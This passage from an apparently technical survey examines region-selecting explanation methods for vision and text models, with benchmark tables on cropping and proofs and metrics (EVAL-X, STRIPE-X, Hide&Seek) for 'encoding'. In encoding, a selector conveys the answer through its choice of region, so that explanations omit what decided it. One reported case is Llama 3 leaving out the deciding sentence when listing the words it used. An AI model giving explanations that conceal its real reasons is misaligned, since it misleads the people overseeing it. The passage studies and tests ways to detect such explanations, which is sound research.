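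Yamaguchi and Nishida tested whether the answers depended on the relations by replacing the relations with ones written for other images. They did the same with ordinary chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning and keeps the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought, own text | Chain of thought, random text | Relations only, own | Relations only, random |
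|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.73 | 51.96 | 26.10 | 54.98 | 12.39 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.41 | 54.56 | 32.64 | 48.03 | 11.80 |
| Gemma3-12B | 44.17 | 24.64 | 4.50 | 17.42 | 0.58 |

The fall from 54.98% to 12.39% confirms that the image is absent, but not that the answers rest strictly on the relations, as they conclude. A model that has only the question and some irrelevant relations was bound to do badly. The chain-of-thought results are more surprising, because the wrong text halved Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy even though the model still had the image.

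Qwen3-VL-8B scores about 6 points lower when it answers from relations than when it answers directly. Gemma3-12B scores about 27 points lower, but it also loses nearly 20 points when it uses chain of thought with the image, so much of its drop seems to come from having the model write something first. The drop also depends on the task. On MME, a set of yes-or-no questions that mostly test perception, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 89.30% to 69.00%. On MMMU, which has harder questions from many academic subjects, it fell only from 42.00% to 37.78%.

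#### When the evidence contains the answer

In the pancake example, all three relations begin with the correct answer. The instructions ask for relations that help "to answer the question", and the model sees both the question and the whole image when it writes them. It can work out the answer from anything in the image and put that answer into a relation, so that the second step involves little more than copying it. The relations may then contain the model's conclusion without its reasons.

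For the image of the land bird over water, the model might write the relation "bird, is a, waterbird". The answering step would then output "waterbird" without receiving any pixels, but the water could be why the model wrote that relation. A user can at least see that the relation states the answer, which is much harder to notice when the choice of region conveys it.

Better relations raise accuracy. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.34%, close to its 60.73% with the image. The gain is hard to interpret because Gemini may have described the scene more fully, or it may just have found the right answer more often and written it into the relations.

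The model could write the relations before it receives the question. This would prevent it from tailoring them to an answer, but it would have to predict which details a question might be about.

### What a crop leaves out

A crop keeps the original pixels but can lose the surroundings that give them meaning. Zhang and Pan examined nine candidate crops for each of 5,349 questions about scanned documents. The recognized text contained the correct answer in 19,221 of those crops, but the reader model still answered incorrectly on 2,699 of them (14%).

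Some of these were not really misreadings. One question asked which authorities would reconsider a hypothesis about two drugs. The reader's answer began "The authorities including FDA/EMEA", and the scoring marked it wrong because it was much longer than the expected "FDA/EMEA". In other cases, the crop may have contained the answer but too little of the surrounding context to identify it.

#### A number without its label

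An invoice can contain a dozen amounts, and a tight crop around one of them doesn't show whether it is the total or the tax. In *Learning to Look Again*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2026) so sometimes widen their crops to keep a number with its unit or a value with its field label. Their system also keeps a small copy of the whole image, so a crop doesn't have to make sense on its own.

Zhang and Pan measured how much a model needs the surroundings of text in a photograph to answer questions about it, using questions that shared a word with the text. The model was right 22.3% of the time when it saw only the matching line. Adding the neighbouring text raised this to 42.0%, and adding a wide margin of the scene raised it to 52.8%.

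#### A second object

One V* question asks whether a telephone is to the left or right of a hand lamp. The reader answered wrongly from a crop around the top-ranked region and correctly from a crop that covered both objects. With two separate close-ups, the reader would also need the coordinates of each crop, since neither would show where the telephone is relative to the lamp.

Popa and colleagues report the same kind of failure, in which a crop kept only one of two objects and helped overturn a correct answer. In one experiment, LOCI's critic received crops of exactly the objects that people had annotated, mixed with three irrelevant ones. When the instructions allowed it to reject everything, it did so for 34% of the questions. Missing context could explain this, though the critic may just be very strict.

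#### A chart's axis

A close-up of one bar shows its colour and perhaps its label, but you need the axis to read its height. Questions that compare bars need even more of the chart. In an example from Zhang and Pan, the reader was asked about the fourth most popular emotion and answered "Sadness" from its crop, when the correct answer was "Inspired". Even with a perfect crop of the right bar, the reader would have needed the other bars to rank it.

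#### Scattered evidence

Sometimes no small region looks like evidence on its own. To find where one line in a tangle ends, a person follows it across the picture, and each piece of it looks much like pieces of the other lines. *CAVE* (Guo, Leng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACER-Bench, a benchmark of 980 such questions. On tracing lines, people scored 100%, GPT-5.2 58.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.5%. On a navigation task whose rules change along the way, people scored 95.2%, GPT-5.2 52.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.1%.

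These models had the whole image, so removing it did not cause their errors. Across this and similar benchmarks, the models tested were generally less accurate when the pieces of evidence were further apart and when a question needed more steps. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to zoom in more usefully, which raised its accuracy on line tracing from 22.9% to 31.4%. That model also had the original image. A model that had to answer from a single crop would do even worse on these questions.

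### The cost for different types of question

Zhang and Pan ran the same reader on several benchmarks, so we can compare types of question. The table gives scores out of 100 and, in brackets, the average share of the image that each crop covered. The scores for documents and infographics give partial credit for near matches. The small copy is the whole image shrunk to at most 512 pixels on its longer side, compared with 1,536 for the ordinary view.

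| Type of question | Whole image | Whole image, small copy | Narrow crop | Wider crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects in photographs | 69.6 | 66.0 | 79.1 (13.4%) | 83.2 (19.1%) |
| Documents | 90.3 | 86.9 | 50.8 (5.7%) | 71.2 (24.9%) |
| Infographics | 74.3 | 53.3 | 28.2 (4.5%) | 68.6 (50.5%) |
| Charts | 78.5 | 75.1 | 24.6 (10.1%) | 33.6 (27.1%) |
| Text in photographs | 70.8 | 69.4 | 38.4 (12.6%) | 39.6 (14.4%) |

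For small objects, a sharp crop is better than the whole scene because detail matters most. But a blurry copy of a whole chart scores 75.1, more than twice as much as a sharp crop of a quarter of it. Infographics need both detail and breadth, so the blurry copy and the sharp crop both do badly.

Popa and colleagues found a similar split with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. Combining answers from crops with the full-image answer in a vote raised accuracy on V* from 78.5% to 90.1%, but lowered the score on infographics from 82.0 to 79.8.

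#### How much of the loss is the selector's fault

Part of the drop in score shown in the table comes from choosing the wrong crop, which a better selector could avoid. For charts, Zhang and Pan also ran the selector with a question from a different example, and the score fell only from 24.6 to 23.8. Matching words evidently does little to find the right part of a chart. A fixed crop of the centre, covering 45.2% of the image, scored 44.5. For text in photographs, about three quarters of the questions had no matching word, so the selector usually used a default region.

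The clearest evidence comes from documents. On 1,605 questions, the reader scored 47.4 with the top-ranked crop. Zhang and Pan then used the correct answers to choose among the candidate crops. The score rose to 73.9 when they chose a crop containing the answer, whenever there was one, and to 90.3, about what the reader scores with whole pages, when they chose the crop from which it did best. No real selector has the correct answers, but a suitable crop was usually available. The best crops covered 37.0% of the page on average, compared with 13.0% for crops chosen only because they contained the answer, so a selector that aims for the smallest region containing the answer may choose too small a crop.

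They also trained a ranking program on records of which crops had led the reader to correct answers. It scored 79.8 on the same 1,605 questions, using crops that covered 46.0% of the page.

None of these results isolates the effect of withholding the whole image. Zhang and Pan never gave the reader the crop and the whole image together, and Bousselham and colleagues never gave the answering step the crops alone. Testing the same model on the same crops, with and without the whole image, would show how much accuracy is lost by guaranteeing that the model cannot use the rest of the image.

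#### When a larger selection helps

A wider region helps when the missing context is nearby and the selector can predict where it is. A form's label is usually beside its value, so extending the crop along the row is a simple way to include it. A chart's axes and legend are also in predictable places, but a crop that includes them covers most of the chart. Such a crop can still exclude the rest of the page or a neighbouring chart.

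Adding a second region helps when the question names two things. On V*, enclosing the two top-ranked regions in one rectangle raised accuracy on questions about relative position from 73.7% to 85.5%. For questions about one object's attributes, such as its colour, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 115.

A single rectangle is wasteful when the two objects are far apart, because it includes everything between them. On infographics, the wider crop kept 92% of the full-image score but covered half of the image. The exclusion guarantee still holds for the other half, but a crop this large does little to show which details the answer depends on. An early mask like iFAM's could keep two distant regions in their original positions and remove everything between them.

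Selecting several regions helps less when the question doesn't say where to look. In the line-tracing task, the selector can't find the relevant pieces of line by matching words or detecting objects. It would have to trace the line to choose them, which would already give the answer.

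## Can the choice of region give away the answer?

The exclusion guarantee doesn't prevent encoding, in which the selector predicts the answer from the whole image and conveys it through its choice of region.

Suppose the selector recognizes the land bird over water. It passes on only the top-left patch, as it does for every land bird, and it passes on only the bottom-right patch for every waterbird. The predictor ignores the pixels, which mostly show sky or water, and answers from the patch's position. Repainting the selected patch would expose this simple code, because the answer wouldn't change. But a predictor that relied mostly on position and a little on the pixels would pass that test.

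Such a code can arise in training without anyone designing it. Early on, the selector may happen to choose the top-left patch slightly more often for land birds. The predictor then learns to give "land bird" a higher probability when it receives that patch. This makes the top-left patch a better choice for land birds, so training makes the selector choose it more often, and the predictor raises the probability further. A code that always works has a lower total loss than any selection in the earlier example, where the lowest was 0.20, for two patches of water with a penalty of 0.02 per patch. The code needs only one patch and has no prediction loss, so its total is 0.02.

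A user would probably notice a patch of empty sky, but the selector can also hide a code in a region that looks sensible. For example, it could put nine patches on the bird's head and the tenth just to the left of the head for a land bird, or just to the right for a waterbird. The user would see the bird's head in both cases and might not notice that the position of the tenth patch gives away the answer.

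### How much a region can convey

A selector with N possible regions can convey up to log₂ N bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

| What the selector chooses | Possible choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One patch out of 196 | 196 | 7.6 |
| Two patches | 19,110 | 14 |
| Ten patches | about 18 quadrillion | 54 |
| A box with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 1000 | about 250 billion | 38 |

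There are 500,500 ways to choose the box's left and right edges from 1,001 values, and just as many ways to choose its top and bottom.

Telling land birds from waterbirds takes 1 bit, picking one of four options takes 2, and naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes about 10. The choice of a single patch doesn't carry quite enough information to identify an ImageNet category, but the choice of two carries more than enough, and the choice of ten could convey five ImageNet labels.

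These figures are upper limits, and a trained model may use none of this capacity. But they show that giving the selector fewer choices is not a practical remedy. Any two regions are enough to convey one bit. Four boxes are enough for a four-option question, even if they differ by only a thousandth of the image's width, which is too little for a user to tell them apart.

A position code also works only if the predictor has learned it, so the risk is greatest when the selector and predictor train together. In Q-CueGraph, for example, the reader is an unmodified model that never trained with the selector, so it could not have learned such a code.

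### Why joint training rewards encoding

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that under certain conditions the best jointly trained pair selects at most one input per example. For our bird model, an input is a patch. The proof assumes that:

- the full set of inputs determines the label, with no noise
- there are at least as many inputs as labels
- every additional selected input increases the penalty
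- the predictor can tell which inputs are missing

The selector receives every input, so it can work out the label. It can then assign a different input to each label and select only the input assigned to the correct one. The predictor identifies the label from which input was selected and is always right, so no other pair of selector and predictor can have a lower prediction loss. A pair that selects more inputs has a larger penalty without a lower prediction loss, so it can't be the best.

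When there are more labels than inputs, the selector needs more than one. With D inputs and K labels, the number it needs is the smallest j for which

C(D,0) + C(D,1) + … + C(D,j) ≥ K

where C(D,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of D. For 196 patches and 1,000 labels, selecting nothing or one patch gives only 197 masks, but allowing two patches gives 19,307, so j is 2. Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to noisy labels. Each mask can then stand for a set of probabilities, such as 70% land bird and 30% waterbird.

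The proof describes the best possible pair of selector and predictor, which ordinary training may never find, but in one experiment training came very close. L2X, which trains the two together, classified handwritten digits from a single pixel with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a model that received all 784 pixels. One pixel's value can't identify a digit that reliably, so the pixel's location must have conveyed the digit.

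### Inputs that decide which others matter

Encoding can also leave out part of the evidence even when the selected part is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines which scan is informative. If the result is abnormal, doctors should look at images of the heart. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

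Suppose a blood test determines which scan is relevant. A selector can use the test result to choose the scan, then pass on only that scan. The predictor can infer the test result from which scan it receives, so its predictions are just as accurate, and the selector avoids the penalty for selecting another input. The user sees a relevant scan but never learns that the blood test mattered. Jethani and colleagues prove that this omission scores better under the usual training objective whenever each branch of the decision uses a different set of inputs.

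The troponin result is a switch feature, an input that decides which other inputs matter. An input is also a switch feature if the answer depends on which side of a threshold it falls. In a photograph, snow could be a switch feature if a bird had different plumage in winter. The selector might pass on the bill in winter scenes and the wing in summer scenes, but never pass on the snow.

Jethani and colleagues tested this with eleven random numbers, where the sign of the eleventh decided which of the others determined the label. Three jointly trained methods selected the eleventh number in only 24% to 62% of examples, although it mattered in all of them. In theory, the best jointly trained pair would never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the times it was selected to imperfect training or, for L2X, to a limit that allowed more inputs than necessary.

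### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random regions, so that it never learns a code. The two parts have separate objectives:

Predictor: minimize −ln p(correct label | x_R, R), where R is a random region

Selector: minimize −ln p(correct label | x_S, S) + λ · |S|, where S is its own choice

A coin toss determines whether each input belongs to R. Because the tosses don't depend on the image, the shape and position of R carry no information about the label. The predictor can lower its loss only by learning how likely each label is, given the pixels in R. A patch of sky in the top-left corner appears equally often with both kinds of bird, so the predictor learns to treat it as uninformative, and the selector gains nothing by choosing it.

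EVAL-X is a separate predictor, also trained on random regions, for testing other methods. It predicts the answer from the regions a selector has chosen. If the selector's own predictor is accurate and EVAL-X is not, the selector may have encoded the answer in its choice of region. The table gives percentage accuracy on handwritten digits. INVASE is another jointly trained method, and BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X that serves as a control.

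| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

An accuracy of 11.4% is close to guessing among ten digits. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because they differ mainly in whether the predictor trains on the selector's own choices. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none at all.

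When the task was to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' regions on 50 scans, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and the next best, BASE-X, 2.29. The rankings show that REAL-X's regions were more plausible, but the evidence about encoding comes from the EVAL-X scores.

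Holvoet makes a similar comparison by subtracting the accuracy of a separately trained predictor from that of the selector's own predictor. For L2X on the digits, the difference is about 85 points. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) treats a 10% drop under EVAL-X as a sign of encoding.

But a drop can also occur because EVAL-X never trained on regions as small as the one it is scoring. With 196 patches, coin tosses select about 98 on average and almost never as few as ten, so EVAL-X might do badly on a good ten-patch region. In a test with eleven inputs, Jethani and colleagues checked for such errors by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible regions. EVAL-X's scores differed from those models' scores by at most 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same check is impossible with 196 patches, which have about 10⁵⁹ possible regions.

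Another test, training a new predictor on the selector's regions and measuring how well it does, can fail because the new predictor can learn the code too (*Don't be fooled*, 2023). The test would then give high scores to the methods it should catch.

### A formal definition of encoding

REAL-X's predictor can't learn a position code, but its selector can still encode in a broader sense. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make this precise. Take a particular region R, such as the top-left patch. Let x_R be its pixels, and let E_R be 1 if the selector chooses R for this image and 0 if it doesn't. The selector encodes if

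p(y | x_R, E_R = 1) ≠ p(y | x_R)

for some regions and contents that occur with more than zero probability. In other words, the fact that the selector chose R provides information about the label beyond what R shows. In our toy case, sky in the top-left corner leaves the odds at 50-50 if both kinds of bird are equally common, but the fact that the selector chose that corner makes "land bird" certain.

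Puli and colleagues show that a selector encodes only if the pixels in R leave some doubt about whether it would choose R, and the choice changes the probabilities of the labels. A selector that always selects the central patches doesn't encode, because its choice never varies. One that chooses at random doesn't either, because its choice is unrelated to the label.

The definition is strict enough to count some correct selections as encoding. Suppose a brown patch could be either a wing or bark, and the selector passes it on only when the surroundings show that it is a wing. The selector has picked out the bird correctly, but its choice provides information that the patch doesn't. It is reasonable to count this as encoding because the user can't see the surroundings that settled what the patch was.

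Puli and colleagues describe three ways to encode:

- *By position*, as in our toy case.
- *By prediction*, where the selector chooses whatever looks most like the answer it has already reached. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a selector could work out from "not great" that the review is negative and then pass on "terrible", which describes the day.
- *By leaving out a switch feature*, which they call marginal encoding.

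### What earlier scores miss

The image test uses pictures made of four patches. The two on the left show a colour, and the two on the right each show a cat or a dog. The colour is a switch feature that determines which animal is the label, the top one if the colour is blue and the bottom one if it is red.

Suppose the selector passes on only the animal that determines the label. A user who sees a dog in the top right, without knowing the colour, should be only 75% sure that the label is "dog". That label is certain if the colour is blue and has a 50% chance if the colour is red. But a user who knows how the selector works can infer from its choice of the top right that the colour is blue, which makes the label certain.

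When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it learned to make exactly this choice on every image. Its predictor could give the correct label a probability of only 75%, but if it recognized the animals perfectly, that label would always be its top prediction, because the selector always shows it the animal that matters. Accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the problem, and scores based on probabilities are more informative.

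The table compares three such scores, and higher is better for all three. ROAR removes the region, trains a classifier on the rest, and gives a high score if that classifier does badly. The EVAL-X score here is the average log probability that the EVAL-X model gives to the correct label. Puli and colleagues propose the third score, STRIPE-X.

| What the selector passes on | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
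|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that decides the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of the two colour patches, as a code for the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best fits the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that decides the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding selectors the top score. Once the deciding animal is removed, the colour and the other animal don't help predict the label, so ROAR scores the removed patch as a complete explanation.

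EVAL-X does better, since it gives its highest score to the selector that picks both the colour and the right animal. Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But a selector limited to one patch can't reach that score in this task, and one-patch selectors that encode can score higher than those that don't. Two that encode score −0.41, while one that always picks the bottom animal scores −0.61.

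STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(y; E_R | x_R)

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given what the region shows. It measures how much the choice adds about the label, and it is zero exactly when there is no encoding. A selector that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69, the score for guessing between two equally likely labels. Any lower score is a sign of encoding, and all three encoding selectors score lower.

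The result depends on the weight α, which Puli and colleagues set to 20. For the selector that passes on only the deciding animal, their estimate of the mutual information is about 0.023. With perfect recognition of the animals, it would be about 0.22, so the estimate missed most of the encoding. With a weight of 10 and the same estimate, the selector would have scored −0.64 and passed. They prove that for any pair of encoding and non-encoding selectors, some weight ranks the two correctly, but no single weight works for every pair. A selector that rarely encodes could still pass.

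Puli and colleagues also tested the language model Llama 3 on made-up film reviews. Each review contained one adjective for the day and one for the film, followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model to judge the film and to list all the words it had used. In over 70% of cases, it listed the correct adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78. Asking the model to list every word it used therefore did not prevent encoding, although other prompts might work better.

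### Hide&Seek

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, try to keep joint training without letting the selection encode the answer. They illustrate the problem with a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. Temperature always matters because it determines which sales affect profit.

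Many jointly trained methods replace a removed input with 0. The selector can remove the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a temperature of 0 means "warm". The predictions stay just as good, but the explanation for every warm day leaves out the temperature.

#### A lower bound on the errors

Ellinson and colleagues prove that, for a switch feature, conveying information through the selection always lowers the loss. They start with an ideal pair that selects every input that matters. They then change the selector to drop the switch feature whenever it falls in one range, and change the predictor to take a missing value to mean that range. The predictions stay the same because only the feature's range affects the label, not its exact value. The selector picks one fewer input on each of those examples, which reduces the penalty, so the altered pair has a lower loss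 than the ideal one.

The argument works for any range, including the most common one. If 70% of days are warm, an altered pair can leave out the temperature on 70% of days and still have a lower loss than the ideal pair. This is a lower bound on how often encoding can hide the feature. An actual pair may do better or worse.

The result is more general than the earlier proofs because it also covers numerical predictions, any number of labels, and cases where the different branches use the same inputs.

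#### Random draws in place of zeros

Hide&Seek replaces removed inputs with values drawn at random from the rest of the data. On a warm day, the predictor might receive a temperature of 12°C or 27°C from some other day, and it can't tell that this is a replacement. Each input gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives a blend:

z = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

Here x is the true value and x̂ is the random one. Because the mask is soft, the selector can learn from ordinary gradients. The penalty for large mask values starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the model first learns to predict well and then to select less.

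The next table shows results on three artificial problems with a switch feature that splits the examples in half. The figures are percentages, and the ranges cover the three problems.

| Method | Switch feature selected | Important inputs selected | Share of selected inputs that were unimportant | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100 | 97–99 | 3–4 | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100 | 88–98 | 4–15 | 76 seconds |
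| INVASE | about 51 | 83–90 | 1–9 | 79 minutes |
| L2X | about 58 | 44–53 | 47–65 | 3 seconds |

INVASE missed the switch feature about half the time, as the lower bound suggests. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected only that mistake, INVASE found over 99% of the important inputs. In another set of runs, with slightly correlated inputs, it selected the switch feature only 5.9% of the time, close to the 0% that Jethani and colleagues' proof predicts for the best pair.

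The results on harder data are less clear. With real credit-card records as inputs, 28% to 39% of the inputs Hide&Seek selected in the switch problems were unimportant, although it still scored better overall on them than REAL-X and INVASE. With 89 irrelevant inputs added to make 100 in total, no method was best on all three switch problems. Even a coarse grid of image patches has more than 100 inputs. The only image test used handwritten 3s and 8s, and Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently highlighted the left-hand curves that distinguish an 8 from a 3.

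Hide&Seek also lacks the exclusion guarantee because its mask is soft. An input with a mask value of 0.4 counts as removed but still contributes 40% of its true value.

### Which remedies work for images?

A selector can convey the answer through a region's position, size, shape or contents. The table shows which of these each remedy prevents the predictor from using.

| Remedy | Position | Size | Shape | Contents |
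|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the position | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Fixing the size | Open | Closed | Open, except for a fixed rectangle | Open |
| Training the predictor on random masks | Closed | Closed | Closed | Partly |
| Perfectly realistic filling-in | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |

#### Hiding the position

A program can crop the region and encode it as a new picture, without giving the predictor the region's coordinates. But the pixels often reveal where they came from. In our toy case, top-left patches usually show sky and bottom-right patches usually show water, so the code would still mostly work. Hiding the position also removes useful information, such as whether an object was on the left or the right of the scene.

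#### Fixing the size

If the selector can pass on any number of patches from 1 to 196, the number alone can convey 7.6 bits. Even when a box's position is hidden, its width and height can each take any value from 1 to 1000, which gives a million combinations, or 20 bits. Resizing every crop to the same number of pixels doesn't fully solve this, since a small crop looks blurry when enlarged and a wide one looks distorted when squashed.

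Fixing the region's size prevents the model from encoding the answer in the size, but the model can still encode it in the position. A 300 by 300 window on the same scale can go in 701 × 701 places, which is enough to encode about 19 bits. The two remedies therefore need to be used together. A fixed window will also be too large for some objects and too small for others.

#### The shape of the region

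A region's shape can give away the answer even when its position is hidden. Ten square patches can join edge to edge in 36,446 ways, counting rotations as different. The choice of shape can therefore carry about 15 bits, enough to identify any ImageNet category. A selector could even signal "duck" by cutting a duck-shaped region out of plain water.

A fixed rectangle removes the freedom to choose the region's shape, but it usually includes some background. Shuffling the patches would also hide the shape, but the predictor would lose information about how a bird's bill joins its head.

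#### Training the predictor on random masks

Training the predictor on random selections works against every code that depends on the mask, because the masks in training are unrelated to the labels. It also stops arbitrary codes in the selected contents. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a text selector that passes on a full stop for one label and a comma for the other. Hiding the position of the selection would not stop this code, but a predictor trained on random selections would learn that punctuation is only weakly related to the label.

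The training masks should resemble those the selector will produce, or the predictor will have to answer from regions unlike any it trained on. One solution is to pair each image with a mask that the selector chose for a different image. The masks then have realistic sizes and shapes that are unrelated to the image's label. Puli and colleagues train their version of EVAL-X in a similar way.

Random masks don't stop a predictor from using the background. In the Waterbirds training images, most of the birds over water are waterbirds, so the predictor will also learn to associate water with waterbirds. Random masks don't make the selector include switch features either, as REAL-X's choices in the cat and dog test show.

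#### Realistic filling-in

Filling the removed patches with plausible pixels hides which patches the selector kept. Hide&Seek's random draws would work poorly for photographs. Ten neighbouring patches of a bird fit together at the edges, so a network could easily spot them among 186 mismatched patches from other photographs. A generative model could produce a more convincing scene, but it might also add new evidence, such as a duck on the water.

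Ellinson and colleagues argue that encoding becomes impossible if the replacements follow the true distribution of the missing inputs, given the selected ones. Their argument holds for a fixed mask, but a selector chooses its mask after reading the image. A small example shows why that matters:

1. A photograph has two background patches. Each is light or dark with equal probability, and neither has anything to do with the bird.
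2. The selector recognizes the bird. It keeps a dark patch for a waterbird and a light patch for a land bird, whenever there is one.
3. A perfect program replaces the other patch with a random light or dark one and the bird with a random bird.
4. Both patches end up dark for 3/8 of waterbirds and 1/8 of land birds. The proportions are reversed for two light patches.

If both kinds of bird are equally common, a predictor that answers "waterbird" for two dark patches and "land bird" for two light ones will be right 75% of the time in those cases. If it guesses when the patches differ, it will be right 62.5% of the time overall, although neither patch has anything to do with the bird. With more patches to choose from, the selector could convey the answer more reliably.

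#### When the contents mean what they seem to mean

None of the four remedies stops a selector from encoding by prediction. For example, the selector can use the water to classify an image as "waterbird" and then pass on gull-like patches. This needs no private code, so it also works on a predictor that never trained with the selector, such as an off-the-shelf vision-language model.

Selecting patches that look like a particular answer is a less powerful way to signal that answer than encoding it in the patches' positions, because the selector can use only what the photograph contains. A photograph of a sparrow may have few patches that look like a gull and many that look like a sparrow, so some researchers train an opposing selector to find evidence for a different answer.

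## What has been explained if nobody can explain the choice of region?

When a selector predicts "waterbird" from the water and then selects gull-like patches, a person who looks at those patches may well agree with the answer. But the explanation leaves out the water, which determined the answer.

The general argument goes like this:

1. For a given mask, the predictor's answer depends only on the selected patches.
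2. The selector computes the mask from the whole photograph.
3. The model's answer can therefore depend on any part of the photograph.
4. The user sees only the selected patches, so the explanation can leave out pixels that decided the answer.

The exclusion guarantee covers only the predictor, but someone who asks why the model answered "waterbird" is asking about the selector and the predictor together. This argument shows only that the rest of the photograph can affect the answer, and finding out whether it did requires a test. It is harder to say how much this matters to a person who can see the region.

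### Changing only the water

Suppose the land bird over water has a pale belly like a gull's and a short, thick bill like a finch's. With water in the background, the selector sends the predictor ten patches of belly. If we replace the water with forest, it sends ten patches of head. The table shows the predictor's answer for each combination of background and region.

| Background | Belly selected | Head selected |
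|---|---|---|
| Water | Waterbird | Land bird |
| Forest | Waterbird | Land bird |

The two rows are the same, as the exclusion guarantee requires. But only two of the four combinations occur when the selector chooses the region, because it picks the belly over water and the head over forest. Changing the background from water to forest therefore changes the answer from "waterbird" to "land bird", although every pixel of the bird stays the same. A user who sees ten patches of belly would expect the background to make no difference.

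This differs from a position code, in which a patch of sky means "land bird" only because the two parts of the model have learned to use it that way. The belly patches are real evidence, so training the predictor on random masks doesn't solve the problem. Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding is broad enough to cover many such cases, but a user is much less likely to notice them than a position code.

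### An opaque classifier inside the selector

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build a two-part text model whose explanations look sensible even though an opaque network has already made every decision:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the whole text.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier. If the prediction is positive, the selector passes on the three most positive words in the review. If it is negative, the selector passes on the three most negative.
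3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's answer from those three words.
4. Train a single network to imitate steps 1 and 2, and use it as the selector.

The result looks like any other selector and predictor. Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible selector can learn to work this way by itself during joint training. They think trusting a selector when nobody understands why it chose a passage is no better than trusting an ordinary network's unexplained answer.

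The selected words have been compared to the list of numbers that an ordinary image classifier computes just before its final layer. Similar pictures get similar numbers, but nobody offers the numbers as an explanation, because nobody understands the layers that produced them. The selected words differ in an important way, because a person can look at ten patches and judge whether they show a gull, but can't do that with a list of numbers.

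Zheng and colleagues want the selector to be an "unbiased evidence collector" that passes on everything relevant and leaves the decision to the predictor. For our bird, it would pass on both the belly and the head. But to confirm that a selector works this way, we would have to understand how it chooses regions.

#### Can people predict what a selector will choose?

Zheng and colleagues trained two rationale models on one-sentence film reviews to find out how well people understand real selectors. They replaced one word in a review with a close synonym, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only cases where the model's rating stayed the same. The selected words still changed in 22.6% of cases for one model and 33.5% for the other. In the less stable model, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced.

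Graduate students with machine learning experience then studied ten examples of a model's selections before and after such a replacement. For each of 20 new sentences, they had to pick the real selections from two options. In total, they got 45 of 80 answers right, while guessing would have given about 40.

This shows that people could not predict these selectors, but not that the selectors had already computed a rating. A review often contains several sets of words that would justify the same rating, so a selector that had not computed one could also switch between them. The study is small, and both models were weak, with accuracies of 47.3% and 43.3% on a five-point scale.

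### A hidden first prediction

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same problem as a hidden extra step. A model that appears to select and then predict may instead predict, select and predict again. In their film review example, the selector predicts "negative" because of the word "Iran" and passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the answer, even though "Iran" is not in the highlighted text.

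They also explain how training can lead to this. On its own, "disappointed" is an unreliable sign of a negative review, since reviewers also write "not disappointed". But if the selector passes the word on only when it has already predicted "negative", the word becomes as reliable for the predictor as the selector's own prediction. Training the selector on people's highlights also makes it more likely to choose "disappointed", because people rarely mark "Iran" as grounds for disliking a film. The same could happen with our bird. A pale belly is weak evidence of a waterbird, but it becomes much stronger evidence if the selector passes it on only when the background is water. The predictor would then learn to give pale bellies too much weight.

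Jacovi and Goldberg invented their examples of this, and their experiments bear more directly on encoding. They trained a separate classifier to predict a model's answer from the mask alone, without any words. For Lei and colleagues' model, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on news topics, where chance is 25%. On medical texts it did no better than chance. They acknowledge that this shows the masks contained information about the answers, not that the predictor used it.

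In iFAM, the first prediction is explicit, because Aniraj and colleagues train the selector to classify the image as well as to find parts. When they left out the classification objective, worst-group accuracy on MetaShift fell from 88.6% to 82.3%. A selector that can classify the animal doesn't necessarily choose patches to fit that class, but it has the information to do so.

#### Answering first and selecting afterwards

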